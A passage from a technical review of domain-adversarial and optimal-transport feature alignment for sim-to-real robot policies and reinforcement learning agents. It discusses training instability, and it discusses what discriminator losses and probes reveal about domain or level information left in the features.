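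Random pairs reduced success to 33%, even with the confusion loss in place. Those pairs also supplied wrong labels, so this result does not measure what the confusion loss would achieve alone. But the confusion loss did not noticeably improve the matching step. With a fixed camera, the average distance between the hook positions in each pair was 5.9 cm without the loss and 6.1 cm with it. Most of the gain therefore probably came from good pairs and the labels they made possible. The policy itself learned on the real robot by guided policy search, a form of reinforcement learning, so this is one of the few physical robot results outside imitation and supervised learning.

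Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies*, varied the number of labelled real images more systematically. Their robot reaches for a blue block on a cluttered table. One network estimates the block's position, and another converts the position and the arm's joint angles into joint velocities. The second network is trained without reinforcement learning, by imitating trajectories that a conventional controller produced in simulation. The penalty uses flipped domain labels and a frozen encoder for simulated images, as in Tzeng and colleagues' 2017 method.

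They had already randomised the simulated images, but the position error in real images was still 47 cm. They suspect that their textures and lighting were too simple, so this tests one limited form of randomisation. Adding the penalty without labels left errors of at least 16.7 cm, too large for a robot that had to come within 4.6 cm of the block. But with 48 labelled real images, the penalty reduced the error from 28 cm to less than 4.2 cm. With 93 labels, it reduced the error from 3.9 to 2.7 cm, and with 186 it made almost no difference.

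The penalty did more to reduce the number of labels needed than to improve the final robot. When the position network and the controller were connected without further training, the version with 93 labels and the penalty reached the block among unfamiliar objects in 93% of trials, compared with 69% for a version with 186 labels and no penalty. After both networks were trained further together, the two versions succeeded in 44 and 43 of 45 trials, respectively.

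They also varied the penalty's strength, using a feedback controller that adjusted its weight to keep the discriminator's loss near a chosen value. Position errors were smallest at losses between 0.26 and 0.30. A discriminator that cannot distinguish two domains has a loss of about 0.69, while one with a loss of 0.28 typically assigns the correct domain a probability of 76%. In this task, then, transfer worked best when the features still revealed a good deal about which domain an image came from.

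### Aligning demonstrations with optimal transport

Recent robot policies often learn by co-training, which means imitating a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty based on optimal transport. The method calculates a transport plan for each batch instead of estimating a transport distance indirectly with a Wasserstein critic, so it needs no discriminator or adversarial training.

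For a simulated frame i and a real frame j, the cost of a match is

C_ij = α₁ d(z_i, z_j) + α₂ d(x_i, x_j)

where z is the features of the image, x is the robot's own pose, and d is a distance. Suppose a batch contains one real frame and two simulated ones. In the first simulated frame, the gripper is in the same place as in the real frame, but the features are 3 units away. In the second, the gripper is 10 units away, but the features differ by only 1. If both weights are 1, the costs are 3 and 11, so the plan favours the first frame and the encoder learns to reduce the distance of 3. A cost based only on features would have favoured the wrong match.

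Cheng and colleagues train on 1,000 simulated demonstrations but only 10 to 25 real ones, which cover a smaller range of situations. Ordinary transport would have to match every simulated frame with some real frame, however poor the match. They therefore use unbalanced transport:

L_OT = min over plans Π of Σ Π_ij C_ij + ε Σ Π_ij log Π_ij + τ KL(r ‖ p) + τ KL(c ‖ q)

Here Π_ij is the amount matched between frames i and j, r and c are the total amounts used from each simulated frame and each real frame, and p and q are equal weights over the frames. The term with ε spreads the plan out and makes it quick to compute. The terms with τ penalise, but do not forbid, using too much or too little of a frame, so a simulated frame with no real counterpart can remain mostly unmatched. The encoder minimises the imitation loss plus 0.1 times the matching loss.

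A random batch might contain few good matches, so each batch comes from a pair of simulated and real trajectories in which the arm moves similarly. In a simulated stacking test, the penalty generalised poorly without this sampling.

Cheng and colleagues tested the policies on a real arm, both in familiar conditions and with object positions, shapes or textures missing from the real demonstrations. Some policies took ordinary images as input, and others took point clouds (sets of 3D positions from a depth camera, here without colour). The average success rates were as follows.

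| Test | Simulation only | Real only | Co-training | Co-training with transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, familiar conditions | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Images, conditions missing from real data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Point clouds, familiar conditions | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Point clouds, conditions missing from real data | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The transport loss helped most when the policy took images as input and the test conditions appeared only in simulated demonstrations. In the task of putting a box with a new texture into a bin, for instance, success rose from 30% to 70%. The results have no error bars, and the individual success rates come in steps of 10 percentage points, which suggests about ten trials per task. If so, the difference for images in familiar conditions is only six successes in 30 trials. None of the baselines used a discriminator,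 so the results do not show whether transport works better than an adversarial penalty.

*BEACON* (Zhang, Qi and Yang, 2026) independently tested the transport loss on three real tasks, each with 500 simulated and 40 real demonstrations. The average score was 0.49 for co-training, 0.61 with a simpler loss that matches the overall feature distributions, and 0.62 with the transport loss. From starting positions outside the real demonstrations, the transport loss scored 0.36, compared with 0.24 for co-training and 0.22 for the simpler loss. This supports Cheng and colleagues' finding that the transport loss can extend a policy to unfamiliar conditions, although its advantage was smaller here.

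Zhang, Qi and Yang obtained higher scores, 0.79 and 0.56, using BEACON, which has no alignment loss. It learns a weight for each simulated example and favours those whose features are close to real ones. Part of the benefit attributed to alignment may also depend on how well the baseline uses its data. In simulated tests with changed textures, co-training scored 0.32, but tuning a single weight for all the simulated data raised this to 0.45, close to the transport loss's 0.52. The simpler alignment loss brought the features closest together in the two tasks where this was measured, but it did not transfer best.

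### Human video as another source domain

Researchers now use similar penalties to train robots on first-person videos of people. *In-N-On* (2025) describes a small classifier that could distinguish human from robot features with 100% accuracy on new data. The paper's training method adds gradient reversal to hide this difference while the policy learns by imitation.

*EgoBridge* (2025) uses optimal transport to align features together with actions. On three real manipulation tasks, its success rate was 44 percentage points higher than that of other methods that also learned from human data. Because this comparison does not involve a discriminator, AdvDex provides better evidence for the adversarial version. It succeeded much less often with unfamiliar objects when trained without the penalty. All three methods rely on demonstrations and have to deal with differences between human and robot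 bodies, so success with human video may not carry over to simulated images.

### From real images to simulator states

A discriminator can also help a robot estimate the state that its simulator would report. Park and Lee first use SAC to train a reinforcement learning agent on exact simulator states, which is easier than learning from images, and then freeze its policy. A separate network estimates the current state from a target image, the previous estimate and the last action. They train this network against a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories, and use a decoder to check that the states contain enough information to reconstruct the images.

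With only 50 target trajectories, many wrong mappings could still pass the discriminator. Park and Lee therefore also produce an image of each state that their dynamics model generates, and train the mapping to recover the state from that image. Their method recovered 98% of the original policy's return in a robot reaching task, 81% in HalfCheetah and 44% in Hopper. CODAS, an earlier method with a similar discriminator but without the generated states, recovered 90%, 71% and 36%. Across all seven tasks, Park and Lee's method improved on CODAS by 2 to 12 percentage points, so CODAS already achieved most of the performance without the new components.

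Walker2d, in which a two-legged body has to stay upright, was the exception. The new method estimated the walker's state more accurately than CODAS but recovered only 6% of the return, because even small errors can make the walker fall. Behaviour cloning, which learned from target images with known states, recovered 10%.

These reinforcement learning results come entirely from simulation, including the target images, rather than from physical robots. The expert policy also collected the target trajectories, so the simulator and target data contained similar mixtures of states, which is ideal for a discriminator that compares distributions. Collecting such data on a physical robot would require another working controller or instruments to measure the state.

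### Why is there so little evidence about physics?

Suppose a push moves a box 10 cm in simulation but only 6 cm on a real table. Even if an encoder gave both starting images the same features, a policy trained in simulation would push too gently on the real table. Real demonstrations could teach it a stronger push, but with identical features it could not choose a different push in each domain.

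Most of these experiments avoid the problem of differences in physics between simulation and the real world. Tzeng and colleagues trained the controller on the real robot and left them to future work. In Zhang, Leitner and colleagues' reaching task, the controller trained in simulation succeeded in all 45 real trials when given the block's true position, so there was little physical difference to overcome. Cheng and colleagues chose slow tasks and state that they address only visual differences. Park and Lee assume that both domains have the same dynamics.

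Bousmalis and colleagues varied masses and friction in simulation for networks that already had the feature penalty. With 940,000 real images, the success rate went from 71.9% to 74.0% for random shapes and from 69.6% to 68.6% for realistic objects. These differences are too small and inconsistent to support a firm conclusion, although the researchers call the randomisation important.

The ball task in *BEACON* involves physics more directly. The robot has to keep contact with a football, roll it to a ridge in a suitcase and lever it over. Success was 50% with co-training, 70% with the transport loss and 85% with BEACON. Both the images and the physics differed between simulation and reality, so better handling of the images alone could explain the gain from the transport loss. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) reports tests where only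 the physics differed, and in those tests closer alignment could come with lower success.

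## Why is adversarial training fragile on an agent's own data?

Many of the robots in these experiments learned from a fixed set of recordings. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, which changes as its policy improves. Adversarial training can oscillate even on fixed data, and an improving policy makes it harder by shifting the feature distributions that the discriminator compares.

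### Three moving parts

Under gradient reversal, a discriminator that is too strong gives the encoder almost no gradient, and one that is too weak or out of date gives it a wrong gradient. Suppose the discriminator has learned that target features lie to the right of source features, and the encoder then moves the target features to the left of the source. Until the discriminator learns their new position, its reversed gradient pushes them further left, away from the source.

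The encoder causes this lag because each update to its weights can change the features of every observation. The discriminator then has to classify features that differ from those it trained on.

The agent's observations change as its policy changes. An untrained Procgen agent may see little beyond the start of each level and reach the later parts only as it improves. PPO discards each batch after a few passes, so the discriminator may still be adjusting to one mixture of states when the next arrives.

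### The smallest adversarial game

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced adversarial training to two numbers. Their example describes a GAN, but it carries over to domains. Let every source observation have the feature 0 and every target observation the feature θ, and let the discriminator give a feature z the score ψz. In the simplest version, the loss is the difference between the two domains' scores:

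L = θψ

The encoder changes θ to lower L, and the discriminator changes ψ to raise it. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the domains coincide and the discriminator's slope is zero. If both take a gradient step of size h at the same time, the updates are

θ ← θ − hψ

ψ ← ψ + hθ

Squaring the new values and adding them gives (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²), because the cross terms cancel. The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + h²) at every step. With h = 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is 1.64 times what it was. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never reverse it. With h = 0.01, the same amount of movement takes 1,000 steps, and the distance still grows by 5%.

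The spiral arises because the discriminator's slope is steepest just as the two domains meet, so the target feature overshoots and the slope has to reverse. Gradient reversal takes these simultaneous steps because it computes both updates in a single pass.

In alternating updates, the discriminator responds to the encoder's new position instead of its old one. This stops the outward spiral, but the two numbers then circle the equilibrium without approaching it. Extra discriminator steps make the circle narrower. Suppose the domains have just met, the slope is 1 and h is 0.1. The target feature then overshoots by about 1 with one discriminator step per encoder step, and by 0.45 with five.

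Roy and Konidaris write that WAPPO's Wasserstein critic should be trained to convergence before every update of the agent, but they train it for only five steps. Mescheder and colleagues show that a Wasserstein critic trained for a fixed number of steps generally does not converge in this game. The critic's best slope jumps from −1 to 1 when θ changes sign, but the gradient that updates the slope shrinks as θ approaches zero. The gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because it favours a slope of magnitude 1, while the slope must be zero at equilibrium.

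A penalty that favours a slope of zero does work. Adding (γ/2)ψ² to the discriminator's loss changes its update to

ψ ← ψ + h(θ − γψ)

If γ = 1, h = 0.1 and the game starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the distance falls to about 1% of its initial value in 100 steps, even with simultaneous updates. Adding random noise to the inputs of a discriminator with a classification loss also makes the game converge. With this noise, a steep slope makes the discriminator confidently wrong on some examples, so a flatter slope lowers its loss.

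This game is an extreme case, because each domain occupies a single point. Mescheder and colleagues note that unregularised training can converge when the distributions spread through the whole space, and that GANs with Gulrajani's penalty often work in practice. But an agent's features may be closer to the extreme case. A cartpole's state is four numbers, so for a fixed background, the features from an encoder with 50 outputs would fill only a thin slice of the 50-dimensional space.

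### Adding the control objective

An encoder that also has to serve a task network takes part in a game with three players. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analysed this game for image classifiers. Near an equilibrium, two numbers describe each mode of the training dynamics: a, which is negative when the players move inwards, and b, which measures how fast they rotate. When rotation dominates, their analysis limits the learning rate η to

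η < −2a / (b² − a²)

In the paper's worked example, a is −3 and b is about 99, so the learning rate limit is about 0.0006. The paper gives 0.0062, which is ten times too large. At a learning rate of 0.0062, the distance from equilibrium would grow by about 16% per step. Without rotation, the same inward pull would allow learning rates up to 0.67.

In tests on handwritten digits, plain gradient descent was the most stable optimiser, followed by gradient descent with momentum. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, was the least stable and diverged at learning rates above 0.001. Li and colleagues trained DARL with Adam at a rate of 0.001 on all tasks except cheetah-run, although a limit measured on digits may not apply to an agent.

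Acuna and colleagues replace gradient descent with a Runge–Kutta method. Its simplest version computes the gradient at the current weights and again at the point where an ordinary step would land, then moves along the average of the two. In the θψ game with h = 0.1, this cuts the growth over 100 steps from 64% to about 0.1%. For a classifier trained on rendered objects and tested on photographs, the method raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%, and each step took less than twice as long. With a stronger adversarial method, it raised accuracy from 72.9% to 76.4% in about a third as many steps. All of these experiments used fixed datasets, so they did not test the method with a changing policy.

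### What do changing data do to an encoder?

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues list three things that change while an agent trains in an unchanging environment (*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The states the agent visits change, the true value of each state changes with the policy, and the value network's training targets change because they depend on the network's own predictions.

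They suspected that such changes permanently harm the features, and tested this first on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. For the first 1,000 passes through the data, they gave the network either only part of the dataset or some wrong labels, and gradually corrected this. They then trained it for another 1,500 passes on the full, correct dataset. Its final training accuracy was almost the same as usual, but its test accuracy stayed considerably lower.

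A new network that learned only to copy the old network's predictions for the training images recovered the lost test accuracy, so the damage was in the old network's features rather than in those predictions. In another experiment, early features that supported about 60% accuracy on the full task did more lasting harm than features that supported only 30%. Igl and colleagues conclude that a network tends to reuse old features if they are fairly useful, even when better ones exist.

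Their remedy for agents, ITER, periodically trains a new network to copy the current policy and value predictions, then replaces the old network with it. ITER raised PPO's average test score across six Procgen games, with five runs per game. In Climber, it improved the test score but not the training score, as the explanation predicts.

None of these agents had a domain discriminator, but the results suggest a risk for agents that do. A penalty that acts on an unskilled agent's observations could shape features that persist after the agent improves, and lowering the penalty later might not repair them.

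### A fixed buffer beside an improving agent

WAPPO compares new source observations with a fixed buffer of target images. The preprint does not state which policy collected those images. If a random policy collected them, the states in the buffer may match those the agent visits before training but differ more and more from those it visits as it learns.

Suppose 10% of the target images show the agent beyond the first obstacle. In the source domain, the share is also 10% at first but rises to 60% as the agent improves. Suppose also that the encoder is perfect and gives each state the same features in both domains. Once the source share reaches 60%, the best discriminator can still label images of the agent beyond the obstacle as source and all others as target. With equal numbers of images from each domain, it is right 75% of the time. The features now carry about 0.21 bits of information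 about the domain, up from zero at the start.

The encoder can lower this penalty by giving similar features to states before and after the obstacle, which hides the agent's progress from its own policy. IDAAC hides progress deliberately, using a penalty with a very small weight. WAPPO's penalty would encourage this by accident, and the pressure to hide progress would grow as the agent became more skilled.

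Differences in behaviour alone can make two sets of states easy to tell apart. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that learned by trying to make its behaviour indistinguishable from an expert's. Its returns varied widely across ten random seeds. The paper attributes this to a vanishing gradient, because the untrained agent and the expert visited largely different states, and to the agent's deterministic policy, which explored too little to close the gap.

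One remedy is to collect both sets of data with the same policy. *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (Yoneda, Yang and colleagues, 2021) first trains an agent in the source domain and then freezes its policy. A random policy gathers observations in both domains, and an adversarial loss adapts the encoder until the target features match the stored source features. Across nine simulated control tasks with new backgrounds, the average score of one type of agent rose from 228 to 602. Without the adversarial loss, it fell to 176. On a physical robot arm that had to reach a disc, adaptation raised the success rate from 15% to about 90% over 20 episodes.

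This approach assumes that random actions reach the states that matter. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that only a skilled policy can reach some of these states, and they were surprised that random data worked so well. Longer adaptation did not always improve performance, and it is hard to know when to stop without rewards in the target domain.

The discriminator can also receive the true state x alongside the features z. Liu and Cao (2025), in *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning*, use this approach to train a simulated racing car by imitation. If Q(z, x) is the best discriminator's probability for the source, its log-odds split into two parts:

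log [ Q / (1 − Q) ] = log [ p_S(z | x) / p_T(z | x) ] + log [ p_S(x) / p_T(x) ]

The first part compares the features of the same state in both domains, and the second compares how often that state occurs in each. In the obstacle example, the second part is log 6 for images beyond the obstacle, but it does not depend on z, so it gives the encoder no gradient. With a perfect encoder the first part is zero, so the pressure to hide progress disappears.

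Liu and Cao also estimate the second part and subtract it. This makes the loss a better measure of how well the domains align but doesn't change the encoder's gradient.

In the hardest test, a slow and cautious controller collected the target data, while the car learned to race in the source domain by copying a fast expert. The trained policy raced successfully in the target domain. In a path-tracking test, the method still worked with only 256 target samples, and its policy drove about as far as, or farther than, one trained with expert help in the target domain. These comparisons do not include a discriminator without the state as an input, so they do not show how much that input helped. The method also needs the true state for every target image, which may require additional sensors.

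### Imitating an expert from another viewpoint

*Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) gives the clearest account of this instability in on-policy training. The agent has to learn a task without a reward from the environment, by watching an expert do it from a different camera angle or in an environment with different colours. A skill classifier learns to distinguish expert behaviour from other behaviour, and its output becomes the agent's reward. A domain discriminator with gradient reversal removes information about the viewpoint from the skill classifier's features.

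Any error in those features therefore affects the reward. The agent learns with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an on-policy predecessor of PPO, so a misleading reward also changes the data the classifiers receive next.

If all expert behaviour came from one viewpoint and all the agent's attempts came from the other, the domain label would also indicate skill. Removing viewpoint information from the features would then remove the information used to classify skill. Stadie and colleagues avoid this by adding unskilled behaviour filmed in the expert's domain. Some mismatch may remain, because the share of skilled behaviour in the agent's domain changes as the agent learns.

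The paper tests the method on three simulated tasks: moving a point to a target, reaching with a two-jointed arm, and balancing a pendulum. Training was unstable at first, which the paper attributes to domain confusion disrupting the learned reward. After several iterations, the policies improved and their rewards became less variable. Without the penalty, the policies performed poorly on all three tasks.

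If the penalty weight λ was too low, the agent learned slowly and its features still revealed the domain. If λ was too high, the encoder discarded information before the skill classifier could learn an accurate reward. Changing the camera angle in the pendulum task also left too little information in the features, so the final experiment changed only the pendulum's colour. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (2019) reports that the method works for small differences in viewpoint but fails for large ones.

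The penalty may not have caused the early instability in the learning curves, since the policy and the skill classifier also started untrained. None of these studies isolates the effect of changing data on a domain-confusion penalty in on-policy training. One way to test it would be to record all the observations a PPO agent collects during training, then train identical encoders and discriminators on them in their original order and in random order. If training were unstable only in the original order, the changing policy would be responsible.

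### What do the stabilising measures assume?

In the absence of such a test, researchers rely on measures that each address part of the problem.

| Measure | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Several discriminator steps | WAPPO takes five per agent update | The discriminator can catch up before the features move again |
| Weight clipping | WAPPO clips its Wasserstein critic | A critic with a limited slope still detects the important differences |
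| Rising penalty weight | DARL raises λ over a million environment steps | The penalty does most of its harm early |
| Very small penalty weight | IDAAC uses 0.001 on Procgen | A weak penalty still removes enough information |
| Replay buffer | DARL stores 100,000 transitions | Older observations are still relevant |
| Same policy in both domains | Yoneda and colleagues use random actions | That policy reaches the important states |
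| State given to the discriminator | Liu and Cao use the car's full state | The true state of each target image is known |

These measures can conflict with one another or with the rest of the method. Extra discriminator steps help a Wasserstein critic, but under gradient reversal they can make the encoder's gradient vanish. With either method, repeated steps on a small batch may cause the discriminator to overfit that batch instead of learning to distinguish the domains.

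Raising the penalty's weight during training does not help with a fixed target buffer, because the mismatch grows as the agent improves. The penalty would reach full strength as its gradient became more misleading. DARL avoids this problem because the same improving policy acts in front of all four backgrounds.

Replay slows the change in the data. DARL's buffer holds about 200 episodes, so one new episode replaces only 0.5% of it. The encoder recomputes the features of stored images, so the features stay current even though the states come from older policies. A PPO agent could also keep old observations for its discriminator while training its policy only on new ones, but WAPPO does not do this for its source observations.

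Yoneda and colleagues, like Park and Lee, freeze the policy before alignment, which leaves one fewer component changing during training. But alignment then cannot improve what the policy learned in the source domain. For example, if an image-based policy relies on an irrelevant colour, the adapted encoder has to reproduce the features that represented that colour.

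## What information do the penalties remove?

Even if adversarial training converges and the discriminator does no better than chance, the features may still identify the level. The discriminator is a single classifier that trained while the features were changing, and a different classifier might predict the level from the final features. A high discriminator loss therefore doesn't show that the features contain no level information, although a low loss does show that they contain some.

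### What a discriminator's loss can prove

Suppose a discriminator receives features z and assigns the probability q(l | z) to each level l. If p(l | z) is the true probability, the discriminator's average loss is

loss = H(L | Z) + E[ KL( p(· | Z) ‖ q(· | Z) ) ]

H(L | Z) is the uncertainty about the level that would remain for an ideal observer of the features. The other term measures how far the discriminator's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The loss is therefore at least H(L | Z). If H(L) is the uncertainty before anyone sees the features, I(Z;L) equals H(L) − H(L | Z), so

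I(Z;L) ≥ H(L) − loss

With 200 equally likely levels, H(L) is log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits. A discriminator loss of 7.0 bits therefore means that the features contain at least 0.64 bits of information about the level, but they could contain as much as 7.64 bits. A discriminator that assigns a probability of 1/200 to every level has a loss of 7.64 bits, which gives a lower bound of zero regardless of what the features contain.

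An encoder can remove level information, which increases H(L | Z), or rearrange it so that the discriminator's probabilities are further from the true ones. Both changes raise the discriminator's loss, and the penalty rewards them equally.

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. In level A the two numbers always match, and in level B they always differ. A linear discriminator, which can only add up weighted inputs, does best by giving each level a probability of one half. Its loss is 1 bit, so the bound guarantees nothing. But the product of the two numbers identifies the level every time, so the features actually contain 1 bit of information about the level.

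The bound also requires observations that the discriminator did not train on. A large discriminator can memorise a small batch, and its low loss on that batch would overstate how much the features reveal.

### Training a fresh classifier

A better test freezes the encoder after training and trains a new classifier on its features. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) applied this test to encoders that read Twitter messages. In one experiment, the main task was to predict whether a message had contained a positive or a negative emoji. An adversary with gradient reversal predicted whether the message was in African-American or Standard American English, which the researchers used as a proxy for the writer's race. Each dialect made up half of the messages, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

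After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. A fresh classifier with the same design, trained and tested on the same messages, reached 56.0%. It reached 59.7% on 166,000 messages that were not used in the adversarial training. Without the penalty, a classifier trained on the encoder's features was right 64.5% of the time, so the penalty removed only some of the information. In three other combinations of task and hidden attribute, fresh classifiers scored between 57.3% and 63.1%, although the adversaries were again close to chance.

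An accuracy of 56% guarantees only about 0.01 bits of information, so this leak may be small. But accuracy, like the loss, gives only a lower bound, and a better classifier might extract more.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. Using five adversaries lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. Raising the penalty weight to 5 also left emoji prediction at chance. Larger adversaries reduced the leak for some attributes but not others, and no method stopped it completely.

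Overfitting did not explain the leak either, because fresh classifiers also beat chance on the messages the adversary had trained on. Rare words may have contributed. The messages that fresh classifiers identified most consistently contained less common words, whose representations the adversary had fewer chances to change. Rarely visited states might have a similar effect in an agent.

In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) found a similar leak in a network that estimates a mouse's age from the activity of its genes. They used an adversary to try to make the network's features hide contextual attributes, which include tissue, strain and sequencing equipment. The adversary's predictions became less accurate during training, as intended, but logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, still recovered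 considerable information about the attributes from the finished features. The classifier's accuracy mostly fell as the penalty weight rose, but not steadily.

Paul and colleagues suggest two causes: an adversary that is too limited and attributes correlated with age. The second problem also arises for an agent when some states are more common in one level than in another.

### What linear erasure guarantees

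Linear erasure works without an adversary. It applies a fixed linear transformation to finished features so that the average feature vector is the same for every level. No linear classifier can then predict the level with a lower cross-entropy loss than one that ignores the features.

To prove this, let m be the shared average, and let a linear classifier compute its scores as Wz + b. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the average loss over a level's observations is at least the loss at that level's average score, Wm + b, which is the same for every level. A classifier that ignored the features and always output Wm + b would therefore do at least as well.

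The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. In the example where two numbers match in one level and differ in the other, both levels already have the same average features, so linear erasure would change nothing, and a policy network with a hidden layer could still learn to tell the levels apart.

The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy, the usual measure for probes. Suppose a feature equals −1 in 90% of observations from one level and 9 in the rest, while in another level it equals 1 in 90% of observations and −9 in the rest. The feature averages zero in both levels, but its sign identifies the level 90% of the time.

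Erasure can also remove too much. The averages of 200 levels can differ along as many as 199 directions, but DARL's feature vector has only 50 dimensions, so making all 200 averages equal could delete every feature. With DARL's four backgrounds, erasure would remove at most three directions. In either case, erasure equalizes the averages only for the levels and the policy that supplied the data, and a new level may have a different average.

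### Why plots are weak evidence

Li and colleagues treat the overlap of DARL's features in a two-dimensional plot as confirmation that the penalty removed information the policy does not need. They recorded one episode of 500 observations in each training and test environment, then reduced the 50 features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tends to keep points close together in the plot if they were close in the original space.

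The separate groups in SAC's plot are good evidence that its features contain the background, but the overlap in DARL's plot is much weaker evidence that its features do not. Suppose that 49 features vary independently with the state, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that a fiftieth equals 0.1 in front of one background and −0.1 in front of another. The sign of the fiftieth feature always identifies the background. But the average squared distance between two observations is 98 when they share a background and 98.04 when they do not, a difference far too small for the plot to show.

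A more direct test would be to train a new classifier on frozen DARL features from the four backgrounds, then check whether it can identify the background in new episodes. When Gerigk and colleagues ran such a test on robot policies, they could still identify the task from the features, even where the penalty had helped.

The main evidence for the other reinforcement learning agents is no more direct. It consists of a similar plot for WAPPO and the shifts in IDAAC's features when the background changed. Neither puts an upper limit on how much information about the level or domain a classifier could recover from the features.

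### How much do ordinary agents reveal?

Measurements of agents without a penalty show how much there is to remove. *DRED* reports such measurements for PPO agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game. With a linear classifier tested on separate episodes, the researchers estimated the level information as

ln 200 + average of ln q(correct level | features)

This is the cross-entropy bound with natural logarithms, so it gives a minimum in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The maximum for 200 levels is 5.30 nats. The table shows the results for six of the 16 games and the average over all 16.

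| Game | Classifier accuracy | Estimated level information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Miner | 92.0% | 4.81 |
| Heist | 77.8% | 3.68 |
| BigFish | 66.5% | 4.33 |
| Maze | 65.5% | 4.27 |
| CoinRun | 22.3% | 2.29 |
| Leaper | 11.6% | 1.06 |
| Average of 16 games | 49.0% | 3.31 |

Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so even in Leaper the features contain a good deal of information about the level. Accuracy and loss can rank games differently. The classifier was right more often in Heist than in Maze, but its loss was higher in Heist because it gave the correct level a very low probability when it was wrong.

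*DRED* also compares ways of choosing which training levels the agent plays. Choosing levels where the value network makes large errors lowered the classifier's average accuracy to 35.0%, and choosing levels that the features identify poorly lowered it to 19.2%. Across the games and sampling methods, the estimated level information had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalisation gap. This correlation is fairly strong, but it pools games that differ in many other ways and doesn't show that removing the information would close the gap.

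Choosing poorly identified levels reduced level information the most, but the agents also learned less during training. As a result, their average test score was 97.0, compared with 100 for uniform sampling. Choosing levels with large value errors left more level information in the features, but those agents scored 130.3.

Individual games show how weak the connection is. Switching from uniform sampling to favouring large value errors changed the results as follows.

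| Game | Classifier accuracy | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 66.5% → 17.2% | 4.2 → 11.5 |
| FruitBot | 18.0% → 2.7% | 27.7 → 28.4 |
| Dodgeball | 45.4% → 63.1% | 1.6 → 2.3 |
| Maze | 65.5% → 69.7% | 5.3 → 5.6 |

BigFish fits the theory well. Some of its levels have distinctive backgrounds, and an agent that recognises one can anticipate where fish will appear. In FruitBot, however, most of the measured level information disappeared and the score barely changed. In Dodgeball, the score improved even though the features contained more information about the level. In Maze, the whole layout is visible at every step, which may explain why no sampling method made the levels much harder to identify.

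### Policy features and value features

Garcin and colleagues measured level information without training a classifier. They took 4,096 observations from each trained agent. For each observation, they found the distance in feature space to its third-nearest neighbour from the same level, then counted the observations from any level within that distance. If most of these came from the same level, the features contained a lot of information about the level. Unlike the cross-entropy bound, this estimate can be too high as well as too low, and with 200 levels, it relies on only about 20 observations per level.

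They used similar estimates for three other kinds of information. The table shows how each changed in PPO agents on Procgen when the policy and value networks had separate encoders instead of sharing one.

| Information in the features | Policy features | Value features |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in, I(Z;L) | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward will follow, I(Z;V) | +37% | +41% |
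| Which action connects two consecutive observations, I((Z,Z′);A) | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive, I(Z;Z′) | −96% | +324% |

The changes in level information match the policy–value asymmetry. The 96% fall may also help explain why the order penalty added so little to DAAC, since a separate policy network already discards most of the information that links one moment to the next. However, recognising consecutive observations is a different task from putting them in order.

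The policy features gained reward information even though a separate policy network receives no gradient from value prediction. Garcin and colleagues attribute the increase to the training data. The value network influences which actions the policy learns, and the resulting behaviour led to observations that contained more information about future reward. The policy features kept about the same fraction of that information as before. A change in the information that features contain can therefore come from the agent's behaviour instead of its encoder.

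In PPO, the policy features kept 65.2% of the level information in the observations, and separation reduced this share to 52.3%. But separation raised the share from 70.0% to 75.5% in PPG and made little difference in DCPG. PPG and DCPG both outperformed PPO, so agents whose features reveal more about the level can still generalise better.

Garcin and colleagues then added other training losses to the policy's encoder. None was a confusion penalty, but the results show how different objectives affect level information. The table gives the share of level information that remained in the policy features.

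| Added loss | PPO | PPG | DCPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 75.5% | 76.4% |
| MICo | 84.7% | 85.8% | 74.3% |
| Predicting how the game changes | 61.3% | 71.2% | 69.9% |
| Predicting the advantage | 53.2% | 63.3% | not reported |
| Altered copies of the images | 54.3% | 74.9% | 76.7% |

In these tests, reducing level information was neither necessary nor sufficient for better generalisation. Altering the images improved training and test scores for all three algorithms but left the share of level information in their features almost unchanged. Predicting the advantage lowered that share by 12 percentage points in PPG without noticeably affecting scores. MICo sharply increased the level information in PPO's features and generally lowered scores, which supports Garcin and colleagues' advice to avoid losses that add level information.

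Garcin and colleagues suggest a finer distinction. The information that features contain about some quantity Y, such as future reward, splits into two parts:

I(Z;Y) = I(Z;Y | L) + [ I(Z;L) − I(Z;L | Y) ]

The term I(Z;Y | L) is the information that would remain if the observer already knew the level, which the paper calls level-invariant. The part in brackets is level-specific. The paper concludes that a policy benefits from level-invariant information about almost any quantity, and that it matters less which quantity the training loss targets. A confusion penalty acts only on I(Z;L), so it can discourage level-specific information but does not add level-invariant information.

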